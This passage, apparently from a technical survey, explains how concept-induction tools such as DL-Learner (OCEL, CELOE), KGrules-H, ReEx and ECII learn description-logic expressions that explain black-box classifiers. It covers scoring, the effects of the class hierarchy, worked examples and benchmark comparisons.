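The learner stores its candidates in a search tree, with ⊤ at the root and each refinement below the expression it came from. Every node has its own length limit n, which Lehmann and Hitzler call its horizontal expansion. In slightly simplified form, the algorithm is:

```
input: knowledge base K, positive examples P, negative examples N,
       noise (a number between 0 and 1)

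tree ← a single node with expression ⊤ and length limit 0

while no expression in the tree has accuracy ≥ 1 − noise:
    choose the node with the highest score
    C ← its expression;  n ← its length limit
    for each refinement D of C with length n + 1:
        sort the parts of D into the fixed order
        if D is already in the tree:
            mark D as redundant and skip it
        find out from the reasoner which examples D covers
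        add D below C with length limit n
        if D misses more than noise × |P ∪ N| positive examples:
            mark D as too weak and never expand it
    raise the length limit of C to n + 1

return the expressions found
```

The score decides which node comes next:

score = accuracy(C) + α · (accuracy(C) − accuracy(parent of C)) − β · n.

The default values are α = 0.5 and β = 0.02. The middle term rewards an expression that improved on its parent, since a step that has just helped is more likely to lead to a solution. The last term penalizes length. A new expression starts with a limit one below its own length, so each extra symbol lowers its score by 0.02, as much as losing two percentage points of accuracy would.

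The penalty uses the limit n instead of the length of C, so it also grows each time the learner expands the node. If expanding an accurate expression produces nothing better, the expression loses 0.02 each time until another node overtakes it. Lehmann and Hitzler use this to prove that the algorithm finds a correct solution whenever one exists in ALC, because the learner eventually expands every node on the path to it. The proof puts no useful bound on the time this takes. DL-Learner also has an optional mode that periodically keeps only the most promising candidates for expansion (by default, the top 20 every 300 seconds). This saves time and memory at the risk of discarding the path to the best answer.

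### The search on Michalski's trains

The classic version of the puzzle has five positive and five negative trains. The expressions in the table below come from Lehmann and Hitzler. The scores are illustrative, calculated with their formula and default weights as each expression enters the tree.

| Expression | What the step added | Positives covered | Negatives covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
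| ⊤ | (start) | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Train | a class name | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| ∃hasCar.⊤ | a link to some car | 5 | 5 | 0.46 |
| ∃hasCar.Closed | the car is closed | 5 | 2 | 0.91 |
| ∃hasCar.(Closed ⊓ Short) | the same car is short | 5 | 0 | 1.02 |

At length 1 the learner finds Train, which covers all ten examples. The other class names describe cars and their features, so they cover none of the positive trains and are too weak to expand. When the length limit for ⊤ reaches 3, the operator produces ∃hasCar.⊤, "has at least one car". Every train has a car, so this expression also covers all ten examples.

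Accuracy alone would give the learner no reason to continue from ∃hasCar.⊤, but the length penalty does. The learner has by now expanded ⊤ three times, lowering the score of ⊤ to 0.44, so ∃hasCar.⊤ ranks higher, at 0.46. The next refinement, ∃hasCar.Closed, has the same length and excludes three of the five negative trains. This raises accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8, and the bonus for that gain lifts the score to 0.91.

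The two remaining negative trains have closed cars, but only long ones. Excluding them takes two more symbols, ⊓ and Short, so the learner must expand ∃hasCar.Closed three times before its limit reaches 5. The expression's score falls to 0.87 in the meantime, still far above those of ⊤ and Train. The third expansion produces ∃hasCar.(Closed ⊓ Short), which covers all the positive trains and none of the negative ones, and the search stops.

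The refinement search solved this puzzle in 0.8 seconds on average and classified every held-out train correctly. For comparison, Lehmann and Hitzler ran standard genetic programming, which evolves a population of expressions by recombining and mutating them. It took 33.4 seconds and averaged 60% accuracy.

### How much error to allow

The noise setting is the share of examples that a solution is allowed to misclassify. In the kitchen example with the appliance shop, ∃contains.Stove scores 0.8. The learner accepts it and stops if noise is set to 0.2, but if noise is set to 0, it tries longer expressions until one also excludes the shop.

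Lehmann and Hitzler measured this trade-off on the 337 chemical compounds of their cancer test, using ten-fold cross-validation:

| Noise | Accuracy on held-out compounds | Running time (seconds) | Length of expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 62.9% | 0.6 | 4.9 |
| 36% | 65.9% | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| 32% | 67.4% | 160 | 10.7 |
| 28% | 66.5% | 3,158 | 29.6 |

Lowering the noise setting from 32% to 28% made the search about twenty times longer and nearly tripled the length of the learned expression, without improving accuracy. The gap between training and held-out accuracy also widened as the noise setting fell, which Lehmann and Hitzler interpret as a sign of overfitting. One expression learned at 28% requires that a compound contain none of four kinds of atom. The compound must also have either at least three halide structures, not counting one type, or both a positive Ames test (a laboratory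 test for mutations) and at least five bonds that are not of type 7. A chemist can read this expression, but some of its clauses may be there only to fit a few compounds in the training set.

The same risk arises when the labels come from a classifier. At a noise setting of 0, the learner searches for an expression that accounts for every decision, including those that look like exceptions only because an annotator missed something. If the annotations in the market test had included the man on the forklift, the learner would still have accepted ∃contains.SentientAgent at a setting of 0.05, with its one error in twenty, but at 0 it would have looked for a more complicated expression.

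### CELOE

The algorithm described so far is called OCEL and is one of several in DL-Learner. CELOE, short for Class Expression Learner for Ontology Engineering, adapts it for people who want suggestions while building an ontology. As *Class expression learning for ontology engineering* explains, these people have no ready-made positive and negative examples. Someone defining Capital can list the recorded capitals, but nobody has confirmed that everything else is not a capital. The paper therefore develops and compares five ways of measuring how well an expression fits a class. This change matters less for explaining a classifier, which supplies both positive and negative examples.

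CELOE's stronger preference for short expressions matters more. The default settings in the source code of DL-Learner show how the score changes:

| Setting | OCEL | CELOE |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for improving on the parent | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Penalty for expansion | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Penalty for having many refinements | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Bonus for the start node | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first two OCEL values are the α and β of the formula above. CELOE's expansion penalty is five times as high. If it multiplies the length limit in the same way, an extra symbol must raise accuracy by about ten percentage points to offset its penalty, before any bonus for the gain. According to the CELOE paper, the algorithm is almost certain to find a suitable short expression if there is one, and less likely to produce a long one. This preference usually suits explanations, since people have to read them. It is a poor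 fit for a classifier whose decisions depend on several objects together, because the learner then spends most of its time on short expressions that cannot match those decisions.

The small penalty for each refinement adds up in a large class hierarchy, where an expression with a thousand refinements loses 0.1. According to the code comments, the penalty is there because such a node takes more work to explore. As a side effect, the search tends to put off broad classes with many subclasses, whether or not the classifier's decisions depend on them.

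Demir, Baci and colleagues (2025) report in *Ontolearn* that nobody has actively maintained DL-Learner since its last release in 2021. Their Python library, also called Ontolearn, includes new versions of OCEL and CELOE.

### Why the result is a list

The learner scores each expression it tests, so it can stop at any time and return the best few found so far. The Python version of CELOE in Ontolearn returns up to ten by default, and users can limit the running time, the number of iterations or the number of expressions tested.

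A list is also less misleading than a single answer, because the examples seldom single one out. For the warehouse test, where ten expressions tied on accuracy, Sarker and colleagues list ∃contains.Window first, ∃contains.Road fifth, and the two expressions about absence last. Length can explain why those two come last, since the negation sign gives them four symbols instead of three. But the window and road expressions are the same length, so someone who read only the first line would conclude "contains a window" because of how the program happened to order a tie.

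The list also leaves out some expressions that fit. For example, ∃contains.Road ⊓ ∃contains.Building also separates the six photographs, but does not appear. *Symmetric Parallel Class Expression Learning* points out that a search guided by accuracy does not fully expand all branches of the tree. An expression may be missing because it fits badly, because the learner found enough shorter ones, or because the search never reached it. A better way to find out whether the classifier's decisions follow a particular pattern is to write the pattern as an expression and test its accuracy directly.

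### Why each candidate costs a call to the reasoner

Refining an expression takes little computation, because after some initial queries about the class hierarchy, the operator only rewrites symbols. Scoring the result takes a lot, because the learner has to know which examples the new expression covers and cannot work that out from the symbols alone. Subsumption gives only an upper limit. For example, ∃contains.Stove can cover only photographs that ∃contains.Appliance covers, but it may cover all of them or none. The learner therefore passes each candidate to a reasoner, which checks the individuals against the whole knowledge base.

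Kamdem Teyou and colleagues estimate that a simple problem takes a few dozen of these calls and a complex one thousands. Each call may involve many individuals. The CELOE paper notes that retrieving all members of an expression can mean checking most or even all objects in the knowledge base. It also reports that computing scores takes most of a learner's running time.

In Lehmann and Hitzler's experiments, the choice of reasoner greatly affected how long learning took. Learning the definition of an uncle from family records took 13.4 seconds with Pellet, a standard OWL reasoner, and 0.3 seconds with DL-Learner's approximate reasoner, which runs a set of queries through a standard reasoner at the start and uses the stored results to answer all later ones. On their small benchmarks, the approximation barely affected accuracy, except in one part of a poker task, where the learner stopped early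 at an expression that was shorter but less accurate on new hands. They had to use the approximate reasoner on the cancer data, which had 22,373 individuals and more than 74,000 facts, because standard reasoners were far too slow.

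## How do more general and more specific concepts change the explanation?

In the 2017 proposal, Sarker and colleagues motivate the use of a concept hierarchy with a small example from earlier work on rule extraction. Suppose that a program has extracted two rules from a network:

oak ∧ q → r
maple ∧ q → r

Here r is the network's output and q is some further condition. The background knowledge adds that every oak is a tree and every maple is a tree, and a single rule can then replace the two:

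tree ∧ q → r

The new rule is shorter, but it does not follow from the old ones, because it also applies to birches, which neither old rule covers. The replacement would be exact only if the background knowledge also contained Tree ⊑ Oak ⊔ Maple, "every tree is an oak or a maple". Without that axiom, anyone who merges the rules is guessing about the other trees.

### What a step up the hierarchy does to the score

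The same holds for class expressions. If C ⊑ D, then ∃contains.C ⊑ ∃contains.D, because any C that a photograph contains is also a D. Replacing a class with a superclass inside ∃contains can therefore add covered examples, whether positive or negative, but cannot remove any.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier accepts ten photographs (the positives) and rejects ten others (the negatives). The hierarchy has Oak and Maple under Tree, and Tree and Shrub under Plant. Of the positives, five contain an oak, four a maple and one only a shrub. Of the negatives, one contains a maple, three a shrub and six no plant.

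| Expression | Positives covered | Negatives covered | Coverage accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∃contains.Oak | 5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| ∃contains.Maple | 4 | 1 | 0.65 |
| ∃contains.(Oak ⊔ Maple) | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| ∃contains.Tree | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| ∃contains.Plant | 10 | 4 | 0.80 |
| ∃contains.⊤ ("contains anything") | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |

Moving from Oak to Tree adds four positives and one negative, so coverage accuracy rises. Moving on to Plant adds one positive and three negatives, so accuracy falls. A more general concept improves coverage accuracy exactly when it adds more positives than negatives.

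The best level of generality therefore depends on the negatives as much as on the positives. If the three rejected photographs with shrubs had shown empty car parks instead, ∃contains.Plant would have scored 0.95, higher than ∃contains.Tree, even with the same classifier.

### Two expressions that tie

∃contains.Tree and ∃contains.(Oak ⊔ Maple) cover the same photographs, so a score that only counts covered examples ranks them equally. A learner that prefers shorter expressions, such as DL-Learner, will rank ∃contains.Tree first because it has three symbols rather than five.

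If a new photograph shows a pine, ∃contains.Tree implies that the classifier will accept it, and ∃contains.(Oak ⊔ Maple) implies that it won't. None of the twenty photographs shows a pine, so they don't support either prediction. "Contains a tree" is therefore an untested claim about every kind of tree missing from the sample. But if the classifier does accept trees of any kind, "contains an oak or a maple" will give the wrong prediction for every other species.

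Since the classifier is available, the easiest way to test the two expressions is to run it on a photograph of a pine. If it rejects the photograph, ∃contains.Tree drops to 18/21 (0.86) and the longer expression rises to 19/21 (0.90). If it accepts the photograph, ∃contains.Tree scores 19/21 and the longer expression 18/21. One pine is little evidence about birches or palms, so it would help to list, next to any superclass in an explanation, the subclasses that appeared in the examples. For ∃contains.Tree, the list would contain only five oaks and five maples.

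### Building an expression up from the examples

A top-down learner reaches Tree by specializing Plant, while a bottom-up learner reaches it by working out what the positive examples share. The standard tool for the bottom-up approach is the least common subsumer, the most specific expression that subsumes all the given ones. In EL, which has no "or", the least common subsumer of Oak and Maple is Tree, and that of ∃contains.(Oak ⊓ Old) and ∃contains.(Maple ⊓ Old) is ∃contains.(Tree ⊓ Old).

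In ALC the least common subsumer is useless for this purpose because ALC has "or". The most specific expression that subsumes Oak and Maple is Oak ⊔ Maple, so the learner returns a list of its own examples. Liartis, Dervakos and colleagues, in *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries*, dismiss two existing algorithms for a closely related problem because their output amounts to one large disjunction of the positive examples. In a language without "or", the method has to generalise.

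Liartis and colleagues use conjunctive queries. Such a query is a list of conditions joined by "and", with variables for the things it mentions. "x contains some y, and y is a tree" is the query form of ∃contains.Tree. Each query doubles as a rule, which states that the classifier assigns whatever satisfies the query to the class in question. Their algorithm, KGrules-H, has four steps:

1. Add to the ABox every fact that follows from the TBox.
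2. Turn everything recorded about each positive example into one query, the most specific query for that example.
3. Find the two queries that differ least, and replace them with their least common subsumer.
4. Repeat step 3 until one query is left, and return all the merged queries.

Their running example is a classifier that listens to a recording of a cough and decides whether the patient should seek medical advice.

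| Patient | Findings on record | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | sore throat | no advice needed |
| p2 | dyspnoea (shortness of breath) | no advice needed |
| p3 | sore throat, dyspnoea | seek advice |
| p4 | sore throat, dry cough | seek advice |
| p5 | sore throat, loose cough | seek advice |

The hierarchy comes from SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary of clinical terms. It places dry cough and loose cough under cough, and places cough and dyspnoea under lung finding.

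The algorithm measures how much two queries differ by counting the class labels and links that one has and the other lacks. p4 and p5 differ by 2, and p3 differs from each of them by 3, so the algorithm merges p4 and p5 first, which gives "a sore throat and a cough". Merging that with p3 gives "a sore throat and a lung finding", which covers exactly the three patients the classifier would send to a doctor. No single finding covers exactly those three, since a sore throat alone also covers p1, a lung finding alone also covers p2, and a cough alone misses p3.

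To merge two queries, the program pairs every finding in one with every finding in the other and keeps the labels each pair shares. Merging p3 and p4 produces four pairs. The two sore throats share "sore throat", and dyspnoea and dry cough share "lung finding". The other two pairs share only "finding", which is redundant because a sore throat is already a finding.

The number of these useless pairs grows quickly. The three outdoor warehouse photographs from the 2017 test have eight, six and nine objects, so a full merge would produce 8 × 6 × 9 = 432 object variables. KGrules-H therefore deletes redundant variables after each merge. Finding the smallest equivalent query is computationally hard (coNP-complete), so Liartis and colleagues use a fast procedure that may leave some redundancy. A variant, KGrules-HT, also discards any merged query above a chosen size.

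Because of this discarding, KGrules-HT loses a guarantee that full merging has. If any query covers exactly the positive examples, the last query that KGrules-H produces does too. If no query does, the last query has the fewest exceptions among all the queries that cover every positive example.

This guarantee can still lead to an overly general answer. When the algorithm runs on the twenty photographs using only the plants, it first merges the five oak photographs with one another and the four maple photographs with one another. It then merges Oak with Maple to get Tree, and finally merges Tree with the one shrub to get Plant. This last query covers all ten positives, as guaranteed, but also four negatives. The shrub, a single unusual positive, has made the final query one level too general, and the better answer, Tree, comes second to last.

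Liartis and colleagues expect early merges to have high precision (most of what they cover is positive) but low recall (they cover few of the positives), and late merges to have the reverse. For Oak, Tree and Plant, the precision is 1.0, 0.9 and 0.71, and the recall is 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. The program therefore returns the whole list with its scores and lets the user choose. This choice matters because the negatives affect only the scores, not the merging.

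### Keeping the most specific rule

*Computing Rule-Based Explanations of Machine Learning Classifiers using Knowledge Graphs* (Dervakos, Menis-Mastromichalakis and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, produces the same kind of rule without merging. Its algorithm generates every tree-shaped query up to a depth limit, where depth is the number of role links outward from the photograph. It then finds which examples each query covers and combines queries that cover the same set into the most specific query for that set. Finally, it orders the queries by inclusion, with the query that covers every example at the top.

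DL-Learner does nearly the opposite when expressions tie. For the six warehouse photographs, it listed "contains a road", "contains a window" and "contains a building" as separate answers. The most specific query with the same coverage requires all three, plus anything else the three positive photographs have in common in SUMO. A new photograph with a road and a windowless building satisfies "contains a road" but not the combined query.

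Dervakos and colleagues call a rule correct if every example it covers belongs to the class. They prove that this can be checked by testing whether the query's answers are all positives. This strict standard favours specific rules. In the example with twenty photographs, ∃contains.Oak is correct but ∃contains.Tree is not, because it also covers one rejected photograph, of a maple. Liartis and colleagues later relaxed the standard to allow rules with named exceptions. ∃contains.Tree is then acceptable with the maple photograph named as an exception, so a developer knows which photograph to look at.

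Listing all the queries takes a lot of computation. With a single variable, the number of possible queries grows as 2 to the power of the number of classes, so 123 classes allow about 10³⁷. Most of these queries cover nothing, and the program stops extending a query once it has no answers. One shortcut in the version that Dervakos and colleagues tested was to keep an arbitrary query for each set of covered examples instead of the most specific one, so the rules in their experiments may be more general than those the full algorithm would have returned.

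### What the rules looked like in practice

The first experiment used a table of mushrooms with no roles or class hierarchy, so that the knowledge-graph method could be compared with two established rule learners, RuleMatrix and Skope-Rules. Without a hierarchy, the method had no broader classes to generalise to. With 600 examples, all three methods reached at least 98.5% fidelity on unseen mushrooms. The knowledge-graph method needed 13 rules with an average length of 4, while RuleMatrix needed 6 rules of length 1 and Skope-Rules needed 4 rules of length 2. Dervakos and colleagues call their method overkill for such data.

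The second experiment used CLEVR-Hans3, a deliberately biased collection of computer-generated images of simple solids. Every image of class 1 contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always gray in the training and validation images, but it can be any colour in the test images.

Dervakos and colleagues first used the true labels to see how many images the method needs to recover the known definitions of the three classes. Twenty images were enough for one class, and 40 were enough for two, with the third missing one characteristic of one object. For all three, 600 images were enough, or only 43 when they were chosen carefully. The useful additions were images near the border between classes, with similar descriptions but different labels. The photograph of the pine would help define Tree in the same way.

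They then explained a trained network that scored 99.4% on validation images and 71.2% on test images. Its class 1 rule with the highest recall was, in the notation of description logic,

∃contains.(Gray ⊓ Large) ⊓ ∃contains.(Cylinder ⊓ Large).

The rule includes the colour gray, which is not part of the definition of class 1, and leaves out the cube. The network's test results support including gray. Once the cubes could have any colour, the network recognised only 118 of 750 images of class 1 and assigned 511 of the others to class 2. It is harder to tell whether the network responds to gray cubes or to large gray objects of any shape, because every class 1 training image contained both. Testing the difference would require images with a large gray sphere and no gray cube.

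| Method | Fidelity | Rules | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dervakos and colleagues | 85.1% | 4 | 5 |
| Skope-Rules | 77.2% | 20 | 3 |
| RuleMatrix | 58.1% | 42 | 2 |

The other two methods represent each image as a row in a table, with a fixed set of columns for each object, so they need a separate rule for each position in the row to express "some object is large and gray". Dervakos and colleagues could rewrite their own rules in this form only by using a large number of rules. Part of the advantage therefore comes from the logic rather than the hierarchy, which this dataset lacks.

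The third experiment did have a hierarchy, with broader classes taken from WordNet. Its photographs came from Visual Genome, where people have labelled objects, their attributes and the relations between them. The automatic links to WordNet contained errors, so Dervakos and colleagues manually selected 100 images and corrected their links. They explained three networks trained on ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset, and grouped the networks' outputs into domestic, wild and aquatic animals.

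For one network, Wide ResNet, the best rule for "domestic" was that the image contains an animal that wears an artifact. The general class "artifact" lets this rule cover both a dog with a collar and a cat with a bow tie, which would otherwise need separate rules. A more specific rule, "an animal and a collar", was also correct but had lower recall.

Other rules were less helpful. For a network called VGG-16, the rule for "aquatic" required the image to contain an ocean and a "whole". In WordNet, "whole" is near the top of the hierarchy and covers almost any object regarded as a unit, so the rule means little more than "contains an ocean". The same network's rule for "domestic" requires a dog, an artifact and something brown. There is no obvious reason why something brown should make an animal domestic. With only 100 images, the extra condition may just exclude one or two pictures of dogs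 that the network classified differently. For ResNeXt, the third network, the rule for "wild" includes a nose, an ear and a plant. Dervakos and colleagues traced the body parts to the annotations, which include noses and ears in only some images.

### Generalising from the features a model used

All the methods so far take only outputs from the classifier. *Semantic Reasoning from Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Stepišnik Perdih, Lavrač and Škrlj, 2021) introduces ReEx, which instead starts from an explanation of the features, produced with SHAP. This widely used method gives each input feature a share of the credit for a prediction, based on how much the prediction changes when the feature is added to different subsets of the other features. The paper's classifiers predict disease subtypes and tissue types from gene activity, so a plain SHAP explanation is a list of gene names, which few people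 can interpret without a literature search.

For each class, ReEx averages the SHAP values over the correctly classified samples and keeps the most important genes, at least ten in the experiments. It then looks up their terms in the Gene Ontology, a hierarchy of about 44,700 terms for biological processes and functions. Each gene has nearly 15 terms on average. ReEx moves up the hierarchy from these terms in one of two ways.

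The first procedure, Selective staircase, keeps replacing a term with its parents as long as the parents do not cover too many starting terms of the other classes. Suppose that oak and maple are the important features for one class and fern for another, and that parents may not cover any starting terms of the other classes. Oak and maple both move up to tree and stop there, because the next parent, plant, also covers fern. Oak would move up to tree even without maple. Without fern, the procedure would continue past plant to the top of the hierarchy.

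The second procedure, Ancestry, picks random pairs of terms from the same class and replaces both with their lowest common ancestor. If "oak" has no other term to pair with, it stays unchanged, so each generalisation is based on at least two terms. Since the pairs are random, two runs can give different explanations of the same model.

Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues tested both procedures on nine gene datasets with three kinds of classifier and about 500 configurations. Both reduced the number of terms considerably. To measure generality, they use the information content of a term t, −log p(t), where p(t) is the share of entities that carry the term. Rare terms have high information content. Their score, GenQ, is

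GenQ = 1 − (average information content of the terms) / (highest information content in the ontology).

Ancestry consistently had a higher GenQ than a direct mapping from genes to terms, while Selective staircase was less consistent. But a higher GenQ only means that the terms are more general. The root of the ontology applies to everything, so it has an information content of zero and the maximum GenQ of 1. The experiments show that ReEx generalises, but not whether its explanations are better.

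The published example, on subtypes of breast cancer, gives some reason for doubt. "Protein homodimerization activity" appears in the explanations for both subtypes, so it cannot help distinguish them. Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues write that an expert could verify such explanations within seconds, but they did not test this with experts.

ReEx's generalisations can also be logically invalid, because it follows "part of", "regulates" and even "negatively regulates" links as well as subclass links. It could generalise a process that suppresses cell division to cell division, even though that process is not a kind of cell division. ReEx does not test the broader terms against the model either. SHAP provides evidence that the model relied on certain genes, but this evidence does not automatically extend to the other genes under the same term.

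### Keeping expressions informative

An expression can be too general to be informative, like ∃contains.SelfConnectedObject in the warehouse test. In one of their larger tests on ADE20K photographs, Sarker and Hitzler stopped DL-Learner after 75 minutes, and the best expression it had found was ∃imageContains.⊤, "contains something". Its coverage accuracy was 0.375. If every photograph contained at least one object, ⊥, which covers nothing, would have scored 0.625. Some searches on hidden neurons also return only "Thing", OWL's name for ⊤. An expression can also be so specific that it fails on new inputs, as the rule about something brown probably would. Learners have several controls against these two failures, but most guard against only one of them.

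A length penalty discourages long combinations of conditions but not overly broad classes, because Oak, Tree and SelfConnectedObject each count as one symbol. It can even favour broad classes, since one superclass is shorter than a disjunction of its subclasses. ECII limits length by capping the number of classes in each part of an expression (three by default) and by choosing the shorter of two equally accurate expressions.

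A depth limit has a similar gap. It excludes long chains such as "contains an animal that wears something that has a brown part" and makes the set of candidates finite, but it still allows ∃contains.⊤, which has a depth of only one.

By default, ECII drops every class that occurs among both the positive and the negative examples, in order to exclude uninformative classes. This reliably removes classes such as "whole" and "object", because nearly every photograph contains one, but it also removes many useful classes. If the learner counts inferred classes, then in the example with twenty photographs Maple, Tree, Shrub and Plant all occur in both sets. Only Oak is left, with an accuracy of 0.75, and the learner misses an expression that scores 0.90 because of a single rejected maple.

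Sarker and Hitzler ran ECII both ways on nine tests. On three of them, it scored 1.00 either way. On the other six, the scores were as follows:

| Test | Common classes dropped | Common classes kept |
|---|---|---|
| Family relationships (YinYang data) | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Uncle (Forte data) | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| ADE20K, 4,714 axioms | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ADE20K, 7,300 axioms | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| ADE20K, 12,193 axioms | 0.93 | 0.94 |
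| ADE20K, 47,468 axioms | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Keeping the common classes raised the score in five of the six tests. On the ADE20K photographs it also made the search roughly four to fourteen times slower. These are lookup scores on the same examples that ECII learned from, so a higher score shows a closer fit to those examples, not necessarily a better explanation.

A threshold like the one in ReEx would remove fewer classes. Among the twenty photographs, trees appear in nine positives and one negative, so a learner that dropped only classes with similar frequencies in positives and negatives would keep Tree. Adding examples near the border, as Dervakos and colleagues did with their 43 images, counters both overly general and overly specific expressions, because it gives the learner evidence on cases that the candidate expressions classify differently. Adding examples takes more work, since someone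 has to think of the pine and find a photograph of one.

### The shape of the hierarchy

None of these controls can produce a generalisation that the hierarchy does not contain. If there were no class Tree, the lowest class above Oak and Maple would be Plant. The learner would have to choose between ∃contains.(Oak ⊔ Maple), which is longer, and ∃contains.Plant, which is less accurate.

A botanical classification is a hierarchy of this kind. It groups plants by descent, and trees do not form a group of their own. Oaks and maples both belong to the rosids, a large group of flowering plants that includes roses but not pines. With this hierarchy the learner could return ∃contains.Rosid. If the shrubs in the photographs are rhododendrons, which are not rosids, this expression scores 0.90, the same as ∃contains.Tree did. If they are roses, it scores 0.80. In either case it implies that the classifier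 will reject a photograph of a pine, whereas ∃contains.Tree implies that it will accept one. The predictions are opposite even though both hierarchies describe plants correctly.

The number of levels in the hierarchy also affects the explanation. Six of the ten expressions in the warehouse test are about the road, at six levels of generality from Road up to SelfConnectedObject. A hierarchy with fewer levels would have produced a shorter list from the same photographs, so readers should not count the six expressions as six separate pieces of evidence.

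Automatic changes to a hierarchy can also remove a generalisation without anyone noticing. When Sarker and colleagues removed the loops from the Wikipedia categories, they lost a third of the subclass statements. Suppose that one of the lost statements had been the only link from Maple up to Tree. ∃contains.Tree would then have covered only the five photographs with oaks, and the learner would have ranked it no higher than ∃contains.Oak. A reader would probably conclude that the classifier responds to oaks.

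## How can the search be made fast enough for large knowledge graphs?

A refinement search sends each candidate expression to a reasoner, and each call takes longer as the knowledge base grows. Sarker and Hitzler report that a single run of DL-Learner could easily take more than two hours on the ADE20K photographs from the 2017 proposal. Explaining a network can require thousands of runs, because every class and every hidden neuron has its own positive and negative examples. A thousand two-hour runs would take one computer about twelve weeks.

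In this setting, the knowledge graph stays the same from run to run and only the examples change, so Sarker and Hitzler's ECII (Efficient Concept Induction from Instances) does all the logical reasoning in advance.

### One call to the reasoner

ECII works in three steps:

1. It selects a finite set of complex class expressions and gives each a new name, for example A₁ ≡ ∃contains.Stove. By default these expressions use only ⊓ and ∃, each at most three times.
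2. A reasoner works out, in a single call, which atomic classes each individual in the examples belongs to, including the newly named ones.
3. ECII assembles candidate expressions from the atomic classes and tests them against the stored memberships.

The tests in step 3 are simple set operations. To find the photographs that contain a stove, the program takes the individuals stored under Stove and follows the contains links back to the photographs. For "a stove or a sink", it first forms the union of the sets stored under Stove and Sink.

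Every solution has the same form. With contains as the only role, it is

A ⊓ ∃contains.((B₁ ⊓ ¬(D₁ ⊔ D₂)) ⊔ (B₂ ⊓ ¬(D₃ ⊔ D₄)) ⊔ …),

where all the letters stand for atomic classes and the negated parts are optional. An example is "a photograph that contains an appliance other than a refrigerator or a washing machine, or contains a table". Sarker and Hitzler chose this form because they expect people to understand it easily. It has no ∀, so ECII as they describe it could not return ∀contains.¬Floor, one of the two expressions about absence in the 2017 warehouse test.

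ECII builds its solutions in three rounds, with these default limits:

| Round | What ECII builds | Largest size | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clauses of the form B ⊓ ¬(D₁ ⊔ D₂) | 3 classes | the best 50 |
| 2 | clauses joined by ⊔ | 3 clauses | the best 50 |
| 3 | complete expressions, with one ∃ part per role | 3 roles | the most accurate, with ties going to the shorter |

With a hundred classes, the first round tests about 495,000 clauses, and the second tests at most 20,875 combinations of the fifty clauses that remain. These numbers are large but fixed in advance, whereas a refinement search can produce candidates indefinitely.

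The examples have to be star-shaped, like the photographs and their objects in the 2017 test, with no links between the outer individuals. Step 3 follows only the links between a photograph and its objects, so it cannot use a recorded fact such as "this box stands on that shelf". It can use an expression like Box ⊓ ∃standsOn.Shelf only if step 1 has given it a name. Alternatively, a rule added to the ontology can combine two consecutive links into one direct link.

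### Three kinds of accuracy

ECII's first two rounds score a clause H by how well it separates the objects in the photographs:

α₁(H) = (objects of positive examples in H + objects of negative examples not in H) / all objects.

The third round uses the stored memberships to calculate a complete expression's coverage accuracy, which is the share of photographs it correctly includes or excludes. Sarker and Hitzler call this score α₂, and they call it α₃ when a full reasoner determines which examples the expression covers.

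The six warehouse photographs show that α₁ can score a useful class below a less useful one. The three outdoor pictures have 23 recorded objects and the three indoor pictures have 13. Road covers 3 of the 23 and none of the 13, so α₁(Road) = (3 + 13)/36 = 0.44. A class that covered every object would score 23/36 = 0.64. Yet ∃contains.Road separates the six photographs perfectly, while ∃contains.⊤ gets only half of them right. A picture needs only one road to satisfy ∃contains.Road, but α₁ counts every other object in the outdoor pictures as an error. ECII could therefore drop a useful class in the first round if enough broad classes score higher and fill the fifty places. By default, ECII discards all classes that occur in both groups, which removes most of these broad classes.

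The scores α₂ and α₃ differ because ECII looks up stored memberships, while a reasoner can also infer new ones. Suppose the ontology says every cooking appliance is a stove or a microwave, and a photograph contains a cooking appliance of unrecorded type. A reasoner concludes that the photograph falls under ∃contains.(Stove ⊔ Microwave). ECII finds the appliance in neither stored set, so it misses the photograph. With negation, ECII can instead include photographs that a reasoner would not, because it assumes that any membership missing from the stored sets is false.

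### ECII against DL-Learner

Sarker and Hitzler compared ECII with DL-Learner's CELOE algorithm on nine problems. CELOE used a full reasoner and stopped when it found its first perfect solution or reached a time limit, which was 600 seconds for ADE20K I and 4,500 seconds for ADE20K III and IV.

| Problem | Logical axioms | DL-Learner: seconds | DL-Learner: α₃ | ECII: seconds | ECII: α₃ | ECII: α₂ |
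|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family relationships (YinYang) | 157 | 0.065 | 1.000 | 0.089 | 0.610 | 0.799 |
| Michalski's trains | 273 | 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.05 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Uncle (Forte) | 341 | 2.5 | 0.965 | 0.95 | 0.642 | 0.733 |
| Poker | 1,368 | 0.066 | 1.000 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Moral reasoning | 4,666 | 0.1 | 1.000 | 5.47 | 0.785 | 1.000 |
| ADE20K I | 4,714 | 577.3 | 0.926 | 1.966 | 0.416 | 0.744 |
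| ADE20K II | 7,300 | 983.4 | 1.000 | 20.8 | 0.673 | 0.846 |
| ADE20K III | 12,193 | 4,500 | 0.375 | 51 | 0.937 | 0.930 |
| ADE20K IV | 47,468 | 4,500 | 0.375 | 116 | not available | 0.660 |

DL-Learner was at least as accurate as ECII on all five small problems, and faster on four of them. These problems have short solutions only a few refinements from ⊤, so DL-Learner finishes before ECII has completed its preparations. On the moral reasoning problem, DL-Learner found that the single class "guilty" was enough. One of ECII's answers was the longer ¬plan_known ⊔ ¬careful ⊔ guilty, which scored 0.91 with the full reasoner.

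On the four ADE20K problems, ECII was about 294, about 47, at least 88 and at least 39 times faster than DL-Learner. The first ratio is inflated because DL-Learner had already reached its final accuracy of 0.926 after 300 seconds.

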